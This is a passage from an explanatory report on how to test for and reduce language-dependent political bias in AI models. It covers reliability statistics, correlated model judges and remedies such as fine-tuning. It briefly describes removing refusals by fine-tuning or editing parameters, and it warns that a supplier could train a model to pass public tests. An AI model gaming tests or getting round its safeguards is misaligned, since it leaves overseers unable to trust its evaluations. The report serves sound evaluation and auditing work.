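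| A Thai reporter goes to prison | The agency, the reporter | Prosecutors, who would call it enforcement |

The method provides no way to choose between these rows. Rismani and colleagues make the general point that neither STPA nor FMEA can resolve normative questions, such as whether a technology is good for society. The analysis can still be useful when stakeholders disagree. Hong and colleagues listed losses separately for each stakeholder, which requires no agreement. Zhou and Chen (2025), in *E-LENS*, treat loss of fairness like any other loss and start from what a system's users require, using the example of a tool that shortlists job applicants. The agency's users would give conflicting requirements, but the analyst could at least record whose requirement each loss reflects.

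The agency can then run the analysis once for each list of losses and compare the resulting constraints. Logging which model wrote a draft and showing editors where the drafts differ appear under every list, though a censor could use the display of differences to remove a passage as easily as an editor could use it to restore one. Attribution is not neutral. "China says that Taiwan is part of its territory" satisfies the agency's rule, but a Chinese official would object that it turns a fact into an opinion. Reporting the activist's words in Thai protects against one loss in the table but risks another.

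When the lists conflict on a constraint, somebody at the agency has to decide. The analysis should record the decision, who made it, the losses the agency accepts, the strongest objection, and what the agency would have done under the rejected list. For example, the agency might have its London office publish the Thai passage in full and keep its Bangkok staff out of the work. The entry would list the agency's priorities as its reporters' safety, Thai readers' access to the facts, and compliance with Thai law, in that order. It would also give the date of the next review, because a new law or a new office in Hanoi could change the decision.

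## The bias as a failure of reliability, and how much testing would detect it

The news agency knows from its hazard analysis what its assistant must not do, but it doesn't yet know how many slips to tolerate, or how many drafts someone must check before the agency can trust the rest. To answer such questions, reliability engineers write a requirement that a system can either meet or fail, then work out how much testing would expose a failure.

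### A requirement that a model can fail

A tester normally needs a way to decide whether an output is correct, but no method satisfies everyone for a passage about Taiwan's status. Metamorphic testing avoids this problem by comparing the outputs for related inputs. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that labels the mood of a sentence. "The movie is good" and "The movie is excellent" should get the same label, so different labels reveal a fault even if nobody has decided which is right.

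For context-dependent bias, the relation is that a change which should not matter must leave the average score F the same, within a tolerance, ε:

|F(q, l₁, s, m) − F(q, l₂, s, m)| ≤ ε

Let f(y) be 1 for a refusal and 0 for any other answer, and set ε at 0.02. If the assistant refuses 3% of English requests and 9% of Thai requests for a passage about a court case, it fails. A tester can also keep the language fixed and swap the countries in q.

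Other changes should alter the answer, and for these the requirement is

P(y ∈ A(q, s) | q, l, s, m) ≥ 1 − δ

where A(q, s) is the set of answers that a written rule allows in setting s, and δ is the failure rate that the agency will tolerate. For a question about a child's vaccinations, the rule could be that the answer must match the official schedule of the country the user names, whatever the language. An assistant that gives every parent the American schedule meets the first requirement and fails this one.

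Most fairness tests don't check whether a model distinguishes between groups when it should. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, reviewed 37 tests and found that 32 treat any difference between groups as a fault. Half of the 16,000 questions in their own benchmark call for a distinction. In one, a shop that bans headwear may forbid an applicant to wear a baseball cap, but US law requires it to accommodate a hijab. The other half call for equal treatment, so a model can't do well by always drawing distinctions.

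The tolerance for differences between answers should come from data. For *Poli-Bias*, Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) wrote 61 scenarios of war crimes and other violations of international law, swapped the aggressor and the victim, and had a language model score the difference between the two answers from 0 to 15. All seven models' answers differed more for countries in conflict or tension, such as Russia and Ukraine, than for invented or uncontested pairs. But answers also differed when the researchers changed only the wording of the opening sentence. Compared with this rewording, swapping the countries added 1.24 points to the difference for pairs in conflict or tension, and 0.57 for the others. A tolerance smaller than the difference caused by rewording would fail a model for ordinary variation.

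GPT-OSS-120B got the best score partly by refusing both versions of many scenarios, so the agency also needs a minimum standard for the answers themselves.

### From a slanted corpus to a slanted answer

Engineers distinguish the cause of a malfunction from its visible result. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as an event in which the delivered service deviates from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the known or supposed cause of the error.

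Suppose the fault is a corpus full of official Chinese wording. Training carries the fault into the model, where it stays dormant while users ask about unrelated topics such as football. A question in Chinese about a Party campaign activates it. Official phrases become the most likely continuation, which is an error, and the model fails when it produces a slanted draft. For the agency, the draft is only an error, because an editor may rewrite it. If the agency publishes it, the agency fails too, and its article becomes a possible fault for the next developer who collects text from the web. If post-training caused the slant, the fault lies there instead, and the rest of the chain is the same.

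A test cannot reveal a fault unless its questions activate the fault and cause a failure. Users may not report the failure either. Avižienis and colleagues distinguish failures that all users perceive alike from failures that only some users perceive. When a bias affects only one language, most users get correct service and have no failure to report.

The fault can be in the requirement itself, as with the agency's instruction to use official local terms. The agency may discover this only when a client objects.

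### The declared range of use

No one can show that an assistant is reliable everywhere, so a specification has to state how often and how badly it may fail in what Avižienis and colleagues call "a given use environment". For a multilingual assistant, the specification should list the languages, topics and places that the claim of reliability covers. The agency might claim reliability for drafts in English, Chinese and Thai, on ten topics, for readers in Britain, Taiwan and Thailand. If a client asks for a draft in Vietnamese, the claim doesn't cover it, and the assistant should pass the request to a person.

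A narrow range makes a claim easier to defend but can also make it worthless. If an agency leaves Thai politics out of its range but keeps publishing Thai political stories, the problem disappears from its statistics but remains in the stories.

Each combination of topic, language and setting within the range is a test cell. The claim has to hold in every cell, because a low average failure rate can hide a high rate in one of them. If nine of ten equally weighted cells have no failures and the tenth fails 20% of the time, the overall rate is 2%. If the cells are instead weighted by traffic and the bad one receives one request in a thousand, it adds only 0.02 percentage points to the overall rate.

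Published tests show how much results can vary. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) applied 36 relations to three now-old models, using 561,297 groups of related inputs. According to *From Untestable to Testable* (2026), the average failure rate was 18%, but individual relations failed up to 80% of the time. Some of these failures were false alarms, since a paraphrase can change a sentence's meaning. In Abboud and colleagues' data, Qwen3.5-397B scored 2.43 points higher on scenarios involving China than on those involving other pairs in conflict or tension.

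### How many trials each cell needs

If a model fails with probability p, the chance that it passes n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that remains plausible at the usual 95% level is the one for which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. To show that a cell's failure rate is below 1%, a tester therefore needs about 300 trials without a failure. Testing 40 languages on 10 topics gives 400 cells, which require about 120,000 trials in total. A computer can easily generate that many answers, but a person who spent a minute on each would need about 2,000 hours.

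Even that total is likely to be too low. One failure in 300 trials raises the upper bound to about 1.6%. If the true rate were exactly 1% in all 400 cells, about 20 of them would still show no failures in 300 trials. To be 95% confident about all the cells at once, the tester needs roughly 900 trials in each, or 360,000 in total. Good models can also fail by chance. With 300 trials per cell, a model that fails once in a thousand trials everywhere would show at least one failure in about 100 of the 400 cells.

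The trials also have to be independent, and asking one question ten times is not the same as asking ten questions. If m answers share a question and their results have a correlation of ρ, then n trials are worth only about

n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

If a test asks 30 questions ten times each, and answers to the same question have a correlation of 0.5, the 300 answers give about as much information as 55 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 1% to 5.5%. Abboud and colleagues accounted for this correlation by resampling whole scenarios instead of single answers when they calculated their margins of error.

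Measuring a gap between languages takes more trials than ruling out a failure. If a model refuses about 10% of requests in both languages, 300 trials in each leave a margin of error of nearly 5 percentage points on the difference. Narrowing that to 2 points takes about 1,700 trials per language. *Bias Beyond Borders* (2026) scored models' political stance on 62 statements per language. For German, Hindi, Russian and many others, the margin of error includes zero, so the results neither establish a lean nor rule one out.

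### Sharing information between cells

A multilevel model reduces the number of trials by letting cells inform one another. It describes the failure rate for language l and topic k as

ln[p / (1 − p)] = μ + α_l + β_k + γ_lk

Here μ is the general level, α_l the effect of the language, β_k the effect of the topic, and γ_lk the effect specific to that combination of language and topic. The model assumes that the effects of each kind follow one bell curve centred on zero, and it estimates each curve's width from the data. If a language model does badly in Thai on nine topics, its estimated failure rate in Thai on the tenth rises, even if that topic has had little testing.

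The combined estimate is a compromise between a cell's own failure rate and the rate estimated from the other cells. Suppose the other cells give a rate of 2%, which is weighted as if it came from 100 trials. A cell with 5 failures in 50 trials has a rate of 10% by itself, but its combined estimate is (5 + 2)/(50 + 100), or 4.7%. A cell with no failures in 50 trials gets an estimate of 1.3%.

That saving depends on the assumption that nothing sets the cell apart from the rest. The assumption is doubtful here, because the bias may be concentrated in a few combinations, such as Thai with the monarchy or Chinese with Xinjiang. Lim and Röttger tested 30 China-related issues, and two of them, Xinjiang and Tibet, accounted for over a third of the effect of model origin. A multilevel model would pull the estimates for such outliers towards the average and make them look safer than they are. Testers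 can reduce the problem by including known differences in the multilevel model, such as whether a country punishes criticism of its government, and by using a distribution that allows for extreme values. The cells where a failure could send someone to prison still need their full 300 trials.

### When the checker shares the fault

Since people can't read 120,000 answers, testers use model judges, translation software or a second model. These help only if their errors differ from those of the model under test. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one fault disables both a system and its safeguard. For example, a judge trained on the same official Chinese text as the model under test may mistake that text's wording for neutral prose.

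Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the probability that two checkers both accept a false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, it is

p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

If two checkers miss 10% and 5% of false claims and their errors are independent, both will miss the same claim 0.5% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, that rises to about 2.5%. The maximum is 5%, which happens when the weaker checker catches nothing that the better one missed.

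Choosing models from different companies helps less than one might hope. When Gorbett and colleagues read verdicts from the internal activity of 15 models, pairing different model families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method of reading the verdicts, that share rose slightly. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports that on one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, so this problem may grow as models improve.

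Adding judges soon stops helping too. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, and compared them with the majority view of 100 people. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the panel was worth

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right almost always. Waight and colleagues' project used six model judges. If their errors were equally correlated, that panel would be worth about two votes, though nobody has measured this for questions about governments.

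Models can also share a bias when they translate. Lerner and Yvon (2025), in *Assessing the Political Fairness of Multilingual LLMs*, had five models translate European Parliament speeches between 21 languages. All five translated speeches by the large mainstream parties best and those by the far left and unaffiliated members worst. The party rankings from an American Llama model and a Chinese Qwen model correlated at 0.96 or higher, so replacing one with the other would hardly change which parties are translated worst. The differences in quality were often small, software scored the translations, and some parties may discuss subjects that are harder to translate.

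Model judges' verdicts also vary by language. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) had models judge the same content in several languages. On one mathematical task, a Llama model's verdicts in Telugu and English agreed about as often as expected by chance (a kappa of 0.002, where 1 is perfect agreement). *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes very low agreement between a model judge and human judges for Marathi, Bengali and Punjabi.

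The results are better for questions about China and the United States. In Guey and colleagues' study, an American and a Chinese judge model gave the same score to 97.9% of 1,505 answers. Both models could make the same errors, so the comparison with a person is more informative. On 150 answers chosen mainly because they were hard to judge, the main judge model matched the human label 82.7% of the time and reversed its direction 4.7% of the time.

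Abboud and colleagues hid the countries' names from the judge to test whether its bias for or against particular countries affected the scores. The scores hardly changed, so that bias can't explain much of the result. This method doesn't work for differences between languages, because the judge can identify the language from the text.

For those, native readers can write slanted answers, mix them with fair ones, and count how many of the slanted ones the judge catches. If it catches a share c, then n trials without a detected failure give an upper bound of about 3/(cn) on the failure rate. A judge that catches 60% therefore needs 500 trials to establish the same bound that a perfect judge could establish with 300.

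### Ten questions about Taiwan

*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (February 2026) reports a small test of this kind. Its author, Ju-Chun Ko, is a member of Taiwan's legislature. Ko asked 17 models ten questions, such as "Is Taiwan a country?" and "Who governs Taiwan?", in both English and Traditional Chinese. An answer passed only if it avoided Beijing's official phrases, was not evasive, and acknowledged the sovereignty and self-government of the Republic of China, Taiwan's official name. A Chinese official would reject that standard, and an answer that only described the dispute could fail.

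The consistency score avoids some of this disagreement, because it counts the questions on which a model gets the same result in both languages:

| Model | Passes in Chinese | Passes in English | Same result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 | 10 | 8 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| Qwen3 Max | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Qwen3 Max is perfectly consistent but never passes. To account for this, Ko multiplies consistency by the lower of the two pass rates, which gives the model a score of 0. Kimi's result changed on three questions, two in one direction and one in the other, so its totals differ by only one. A tester who compared only the totals would have missed most of these changes.

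Ko reports a language bias in 15 of the 17 models, but 15 is the number that fell short of a perfect score. The published results show a difference between languages in only 12. DeepSeek Chat's result changed between languages on four questions, all in the same direction. Ko calculates a p-value of 0.046 for this, using an approximation that is unreliable for so few changes. The exact p-value is 0.125. With ten questions, a model's results would have to change on at least six, all in one direction, to reach significance.

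A perfect score on a small test is also weak evidence that a model is reliable. Ten passes out of ten are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%, and that figure assumes the ten questions are a random sample of what people ask about Taiwan.

DeepSeek Chat, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen 2.5 did worse in English than in Chinese, which Ko takes as a sign of deliberate propaganda for foreign readers. But Kimi and Qwen each differed by only one question, and another Chinese model, MiniMax M2, did better in English. A simpler explanation is that the Chinese questions used traditional characters, which may have led the models to draw on Taiwanese text or infer a Taiwanese reader. Claude Opus 4.5 was one of the models tested and also helped to design the test, analyse the answers and draft the paper, so its biases could have affected both its own answers and the study's methods and findings.

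### What a safety case would need

A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For a multilingual assistant it would have to support at least these claims:

| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The declared range matches actual use | Counts of requests by language, topic and place | Frequent requests from outside the range |
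| The requirements are the right ones | Written rules, their authors and the objections to them; proof that each question means the same in every language | Native speakers who read a question differently |
| No cell exceeds its limit | The number of independent trials and the upper bound for every cell, with full tests where failure would be severe | A good average with no results by cell |
| The checkers would notice a slant | Their detection rate in each language on slanted answers that people wrote | A judge, translator and model that learned from the same text |
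| The tested system is the one in use | Records of the model, system prompt and filters, and new tests after each change | A supplier that replaces the model without notice |
| People can catch what the tests missed | Regular comparison of published drafts by bilingual readers, and the time from complaint to correction | Editors who see only one language |

The agency could run these tests. Three languages and ten topics make 30 cells, which need 9,000 trials, or 15,000 if the judge catches 60% of slanted answers. If the rules also differ between readers in Britain, Taiwan and Thailand, there are up to three times as many cells. A developer that offers its assistant in 40 languages would need far more trials, and until it has run them, its safety case should list the cells it hasn't tested.

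## What reduces the bias, and how well

When tests find a failing cell, developers usually choose what to change based on a guess about the cause. A developer who filters the training text assumes that the text caused the failure, while one who retrains the finished model assumes that later training can override what the model learned before. A remedy can work even if the guess is wrong, but its side effects depend heavily on the stage at which developers apply it.

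### Changing the training text

If state-coordinated media causes the bias, the obvious remedy is to leave it out of the training data. *TildeOpen LLM* defends its extra filtering of Russian text on the ground that Russian law suppresses accounts that contradict the state, so what remains on the web about the war reflects a single viewpoint enforced by the state. It is uncertain how much such a filter changes a model's answers, because the best experiment on scripted news, by Waight and colleagues, added official text to a model and did not remove any. Recent work suggests that developers can't easily remove the influence of such text after training without damaging the model.

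Filtering state media out of training text requires a list of outlets. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) extracted 118 million state media articles from FineWeb, a public collection of training text, and labelled each outlet as independent or controlled. State media sites supply only 0.2% of the Chinese pages, so dropping them would remove little text, but it would also leave most official wording in place because that wording appears mostly on other sites. In Uyghur, state media supply 17.8% of all pages, and 58.5% of those come from controlled outlets, so filtering out the controlled outlets would delete about a tenth of the language's web text.

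The labels are open to dispute too. In 2025, the database the team used reclassified the US Agency for Global Media, which runs Voice of America and Radio Free Asia, from independent to controlled. A filter that applied the new label to old pages, as the study did, would drop both broadcasters' pages along with Xinhua's.

A developer could instead keep official text and label its source, so that the model learns who makes each claim. The closest evidence comes from labels in prompts rather than in training data. Salnikov and colleagues, in *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, gave four models two countries' accounts of the same historical event and asked which was correct. The Russian model GigaChat-Max chose the American account over the Chinese one 71% of the time. When the prompt named the country behind each account, it did so only 14% of the time and mostly called both equally correct. But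 naming the countries made GPT-4o-mini less even-handed between American and British accounts, raising its preference for the American one from 76% to 91%.

Adding independent text in the same language addresses the other half of the problem, which is that censors removed criticism. The supply of such text is shrinking, at least in English. Li and colleagues found that controlled outlets' share of English state media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. They attribute the most recent jump mainly to independent publishers blocking web crawlers. State media, controlled and independent together, make up well under 1% of English pages, so the shift matters most on subjects that few other sources cover. Developers who respect the publishers' wishes would have to buy licences to use their text.

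Translated reporting may help in languages with few independent newsrooms. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* describes work by Jinnai in which a model trained on English text reflecting Japanese moral norms did better than one trained on Japanese text reflecting Western norms. That result concerns everyday morality and might not hold for news about governments.

### Fine-tuning towards survey answers

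Fine-tuning, or further training on a fairly small set of examples, is much cheaper than training a model from scratch. *Cultural Misalignment* tested it in September 2026 with one survey question, which asked people how important God is in their life on a scale from 1 to 10. The researchers had models answer 100 times each as members of 63 groups from China, Slovakia and the United States, such as American men aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education. They compared the answers with those of real respondents using the same kind of distance as Liu and colleagues, here called D, which runs from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for answers at opposite ends of the scale. When answering as the American men, the Polish model Bielik chose 5 about 90% of the time, while 37% of the real men in that group chose 10, and D was 0.365.

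The team then trained Bielik and a small Qwen model on the five groups that each matched worst. The examples came from about 200 other survey questions, none of them about religion, and training took less than 15 minutes. These are the average changes in distance, where a minus sign means a better match:

| Groups | Bielik, trained on five American groups | Qwen, trained on five Chinese groups |
|---|---|---|
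| The five targets | −16.8% | +13.9% |
| Other Chinese groups | +50.2% | +27.6% |
| Slovak groups | −10.4% | +1.6% |
| Other American groups | +6.3% | −13.5% |

The match improved for all five of Bielik's target groups but worsened for four of Qwen's five. Across all 63 groups, Bielik's average distance rose by about 0.013, so on balance the training moved the error to other groups. A combined test of the 58 untargeted groups found no significant change, because the Slovak gains partly offset the Chinese losses. Bielik's five worst-matched groups were all American before training and all older Chinese people afterwards.

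The researchers conclude that Bielik learned cultural patterns that carried over to religion, but Qwen's results make this doubtful. Qwen's examples came from Chinese respondents, who mostly attach little importance to God, yet its answers moved away from theirs and closer to those of Americans. Perhaps both models learned only to give higher numbers, which would bring their answers closer to those of people in a religious country. The study can't rule this out because it used only one test question.

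*Aligned but Flattened*, also from September 2026, found a different side effect. It fine-tuned six models on survey answers from 14 countries and scored how similar two answers a and b are on a scale with N options:

S = 1 − |a − b| / (N − 1)

For questions without an ordered scale, S is 1 if the answers match and 0 if they don't. Cultural fit is the average similarity between the model's answers and those of the people it imitates. Diversity is 1 minus the average similarity between the model's own answers for people from different countries. On a scale of 0 to 100, fit was 1.7 to 11.9 points higher after training in all six models. Diversity fell from between 17.5 and 31.2 to below 11 in every model, compared with 37.9 among real people.

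A model's answers can fit survey responses better while becoming less diverse. When a survey asked how much people trust those of another nationality, 54% answered "trust somewhat" and 27% "do not trust very much". Nearly all the fine-tuned models answered "do not trust very much" every time. Such a model has zero diversity on that question but still scores about 74 out of 100 for fit, because most people's answers are only one step away.

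Survey fine-tuning assumes that an assistant should answer as local people do and that its training gave it the wrong default. Even if both are true, imitating a population's answers may be the wrong task. *Cultural Misalignment* cites Meister and colleagues, who found that models were better at stating what percentage of a group would choose each option than at reproducing those percentages through repeated answers. An assistant that gives the percentages also doesn't have to take a side.

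### Fine-tuning to undo censorship

The American search company Perplexity fine-tuned DeepSeek-R1 to answer questions that the original evades. According to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*, the company identified about 300 censored subjects and collected 40,000 multilingual prompts that had drawn censored answers. It paired such prompts with factual answers but has not disclosed the exact sources of those answers.

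Perplexity's page for its R1 1776 model describes a test of more than 1,000 examples in which human annotators and model judges rated how likely a model was to evade a question or give a sanitised answer. Perplexity calls the model unbiased and reports that it reasons as well as the original. But the company wrote the test itself, and a test for evasion can't detect a slant in the other direction, so a model that answered every question about Taiwan with Washington's position would pass.

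*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) explains that some of R1's censorship is in the model itself, while filters on DeepSeek's servers also interrupt or overwrite answers in the official app. The downloaded model runs without those filters, so a fair test compares R1 1776 with the downloaded R1, not with the app. Other groups have edited or removed the parameters most associated with refusals, and report that the model then answers while keeping most of its benchmark performance.

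These results suggest that developers can reverse refusals with fairly little effort. They are weaker evidence that developers can remove favourable answers, which the retrained versions of Qwen that Ozerov tested still sometimes gave.

### Instructions to be neutral

An operator who can't retrain a model can change its system prompt. Bladon and Bent gave Qwen a neutrality instruction, which cut its preference for China by 56% when they asked which country had acted more justifiably. When they asked which had acted less justifiably, the preference fell by only 36%, from 3.11 to 1.99 log-odds, which leaves odds of about 7 to 1. A milder prompt had less effect. Deleting the standard test's sentence acknowledging valid perspectives on both sides changed the scores of Qwen and Mistral by at most 0.3.

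Asking models for an answer "unbiased and free from reliance on stereotypes" made little difference in tests by Salnikov and colleagues. With this line added to the prompt, GPT-4o-mini chose the American account over the Chinese one in 83% of answers, up from 81%, while GigaChat-Max did so in 67%, down from 71%. Llama 4 Maverick rated the accounts equally correct in 52% of answers, up from 43%. Each percentage is based on 42 answers, so the changes amount to one answer for GPT-4o-mini, two for GigaChat-Max and four for Llama 4 Maverick.

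The same models almost perfectly followed an instruction to be biased. When told to answer as a Chinese patriot, GPT-4o-mini chose the Chinese account 95% of the time, up from 19%. That instruction specifies which side to take, while "unbiased" leaves the model to apply whatever standard it learned in training. An instruction to attribute every disputed claim to its source might work better than a general request for neutrality, though neither study tested this.

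### Another language, named sources and notices

If the bias depends on prompt language, an operator can translate a question into another language, have the model answer in that language, and translate the answer back. Bladon and Bent's results with French prompts suggest this might reduce the bias. All four Chinese chat models moved away from China in French, and Qwen's score fell from +2.91 to +0.89, a larger drop than the neutrality instruction produced in English. But the second language can introduce its own bias, as when Mistral sided with France in French. Translation can also remove clues about where the user lives, which matter for questions about law or vaccines.

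Retrieval lets the operator choose the text the model consults before it answers. It relies on the text in the prompt outweighing what the model has already learned. Li and colleagues tested this with 720 questions about 251 disputed territories, asking each question in the languages of the countries that claim the territory. In one version, a model asked a question in Russian was given only Russian state media. In another, it drew on the state media of every claimant.

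The single-country version widened the differences between languages, most when the articles were in English and aimed at foreign readers. Pooling the claimants' media made every model's answers more consistent, but those answers agreed least with Wikipedia, which the study used as its standard of accuracy. Retrieving from Wikipedia improved accuracy in seven of eight comparisons, which is unsurprising because Wikipedia was also the standard. The four models tested, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, are now old.

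A pool can also contain far more text from one side than another. In their study of the war, Li and colleagues had 215,984 English articles from Russia's controlled outlets and 4,066 from Ukraine's. A system that retrieves the closest matches could easily return mostly articles from the Russian outlets. The operator can take equal numbers of articles from each side, but then has to decide which sides deserve equal space.

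Showing several positions lets the reader see that there is a choice between them. Russian outlets write that Crimea "rejoined Russia", while Ukrainian ones write that Russia annexed it. An assistant can report both, name the outlets and their owners, and add what international law and independent reporting support. This works whatever caused the bias, but only if the reader sees the whole answer.

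The Oversight Board wants a company to tell users when a law has shaped an answer, in a notice that names the country and the restriction. The notice should also cover company policies and informal government pressure. It can't be based on the model's own explanation, which is unreliable. A filter or a system that adds a country's rules to the prompt can record which rule it applied, but a refusal learned in training leaves no such record. Notices therefore work much better for deliberate restrictions than for a slant the company doesn't know about.

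### How equal answers can hide the cause

A company could also train its model directly to give the same answer in every language. Suppose a model's bias towards a government, on some scale of favourability, is 0.6 in Chinese and 0.2 in English. Matching the Chinese answers to the English ones leaves a bias of 0.2 in both languages. Matching both to the average leaves 0.4 in both, which makes the English answers more biased. The gap between languages is zero either way, so a test that measures only the gap would give both methods the same score.

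Chinese readers would benefit from the first change. But as Waight and colleagues point out, the official text would still influence the model even if the company sent every question through English.

The gap between languages is also one of the few signs of the bias that outsiders can measure without access to the training data. If a company trains its model to close the gap on direct questions, the same associations could still affect essays, summaries and other tasks that the training didn't cover, and researchers would have lost a way to detect them. A company that makes its model's answers match across languages should therefore report how far the answers in each language were from a stated standard before and after the change.

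### Disclosure, audits and purchasing

The Oversight Board asks AI companies to disclose government requests that affect a model at any stage from training to use, and to publish a policy for demands that conflict with human rights law. Search and social media companies already publish some reports of this kind. Disclosing requests would reveal a government order to block a subject, but not a developer's decision to avoid trouble in advance or the effect of a controlled press on web text. Princeton SPIA (2026) reports that Waight's team also wants greater transparency from AI companies. For training text, that would mean publishing which sources a company collected and filtered in each language.

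An outside audit could look for the bias whatever its cause, but current audit requirements mostly don't cover it. In the European Union, Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which can include harm to fundamental rights or to society as a whole. A model that repeats one government's account to millions of readers could pose such a risk, but the Act doesn't require anyone to compare a model's answers across languages. The code of practice that developers can follow to show compliance singles out four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation is the closest to this bias, but it concerns strategic attempts to distort beliefs, and the bias may not be strategic.

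The EU's Digital Services Act is more relevant. Articles 34 and 37 require very large platforms and search engines to assess their effects on civic discourse and media pluralism and to undergo an independent audit every year. These duties apply to a chatbot only if the European Commission has designated it as one of these services, and they don't apply to a model that a newspaper runs in-house.

American audit requirements are narrower. New York City requires annual bias audits of automated hiring tools, but only for sex, race and ethnicity. Recent state laws on the most capable models concern catastrophic harm. The federal purchasing order of July 2025 requires political neutrality but no outside test in any language. China's approval test checks political answers far more closely than any of these rules, but it checks them against the official line, so passing it can make the bias worse.

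Buyers can ask for more than the law requires. The Oversight Board recommends standard documentation for businesses and governments that build on a model. A useful contract would add test results for each language, notice before every update, and the right to run and publish independent tests. A small news agency may lack the bargaining power to get these terms. A government has plenty, but if it also defines neutrality, it can use its contracts to push models towards its own views.

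### Checking that a remedy works

Suppose the news agency fine-tunes its assistant to attribute official claims in Chinese drafts. Before training, it should record the exact model, system prompt and filters, state its reference standard, and measure the drafts in every language it publishes. It should measure the worst cells twice, because cells picked for their bad scores tend to score better on a second test even if nothing has changed.

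It also needs a control. Further training of any kind can alter a model, so the agency should train a second copy on the same amount of unrelated text. The effect of the remedy is then

E = (F_after − F_before) for the remedy − (F_after − F_before) for the control

If favourability towards the Chinese government falls by 0.30 with the remedy and by 0.10 with unrelated text, the remedy accounts for only 0.20 of the fall. A similar control for Bielik, trained on another country's survey answers, would have shown whether the model learned anything about Americans.

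The test questions must be new to the model. The survey study rightly kept religious questions out of its training examples, but it used only one test question, which was too few. The agency should keep whole subjects and at least one language out of training and use them for testing. If it trained on Taiwan, for example, it could test on Tibet. It should also test ordinary work, such as summaries and headlines, in case training has changed only how the model answers questions it recognises as political. Each cell needs enough independent trials, as in any other reliability test.

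People from the places concerned should rate the drafts without knowing which version wrote them. For a passage about Taiwan, the raters should come from both Taiwan and mainland China, and the agency should publish the two groups' scores separately. If one group rates the new drafts 0.4 higher and the other rates them 0.4 lower, the average shows no change. Exiles can help where residents can't speak freely, though they don't represent everyone who stayed.

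The agency should then check whether the remedy has made anything else worse. It can test factual accuracy, refusals of harmless requests, safety in each language, and whether the assistant still gives different answers where local law or medical advice differs. It should also count the distinct views in the drafts, since repeating one safe answer can raise the score. A remedy should pass only if results for no important group or language worsen by more than a limit set in advance. The training that helped Bielik match Americans would have failed this test.

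Finally, the agency has to repeat the tests whenever the model, system prompt, filters or retrieved sources change. Suppliers don't always announce updates, so it should also run a small fixed set of questions every week and repeat the full tests if the answers shift. Part of the full test set should stay private and change over time, or a supplier could train its next model to pass.
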